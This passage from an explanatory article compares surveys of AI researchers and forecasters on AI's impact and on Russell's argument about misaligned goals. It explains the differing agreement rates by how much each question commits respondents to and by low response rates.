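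Most of the experts were thus hopeful, like most ESPAI respondents, but not about everything. For example, 68.4% expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. The published highlights of this wave cover the size of AI's impact, dates for AGI, progress on a software benchmark, and everyday benefits and harms, but not extinction or misaligned goals, so they can't show whether concern about Russell's problem has changed since 2023.

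They do show individuals revising their views, which ESPAI has not. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale whose top levels are the technology of the century (8), of the millennium (9) and of the epoch (10). Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% went up by more than a point, and 11% went down by more than a point. The scale measures the size of the impact, not whether it is good or bad.

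The 2024 ESPAI would be the most useful new evidence. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked on a forum for recent surveys that had also found a median risk of about 5% (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon, and on 31 October AI Impacts again said they were coming soon. They do not appear to have come out since, so the latest published answers to the Russell question still date from October 2023, before most of the progress that now makes researchers' views on it interesting.

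### Why the percentages differ

| Study | Response rate | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 ESPAI | 17% | Whether Russell's argument points at an important problem | 82% said at least moderately important |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 17–20% | Whether AI safety should have more priority | 68% said yes |
| Gates, 2022 | under 5% | Whether it is true, and dangerous, that AI will miss its designers' intentions | 58% said yes at some point |
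| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 5% | Whether an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible this century | 36% agreed |

The shares fall as agreement commits respondents to more. Calling a problem moderately important commits them to little. Wanting more safety research implies that the present effort is too small, and calling the claim valid means accepting that AI will go wrong in a dangerous way. The last question adds a deadline and a death toll. A single group of researchers could have produced all four results without anyone being inconsistent.

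The 36% from the NLP survey might also have been higher if the survey had covered machine learning researchers in general. In the interviews, fewer than half of the 11 people who worked on NLP accepted the first claim, but 11 people are too few to estimate the size of the difference.

The agreement between the studies is weaker evidence because their faults are related. In each, at least four in five of the people invited or eligible did not respond, and researchers who delete every email about the future of AI are missing from all four. The other studies do make it unlikely that ESPAI's results come from something peculiar to ESPAI, such as its organisers' names or its payments, since teams that recruited with lottery prizes, stickers and video calls found much the same mixture of optimism and concern. None of them used Russell's passage, so the 82% has yet to be replicated outside ESPAI.
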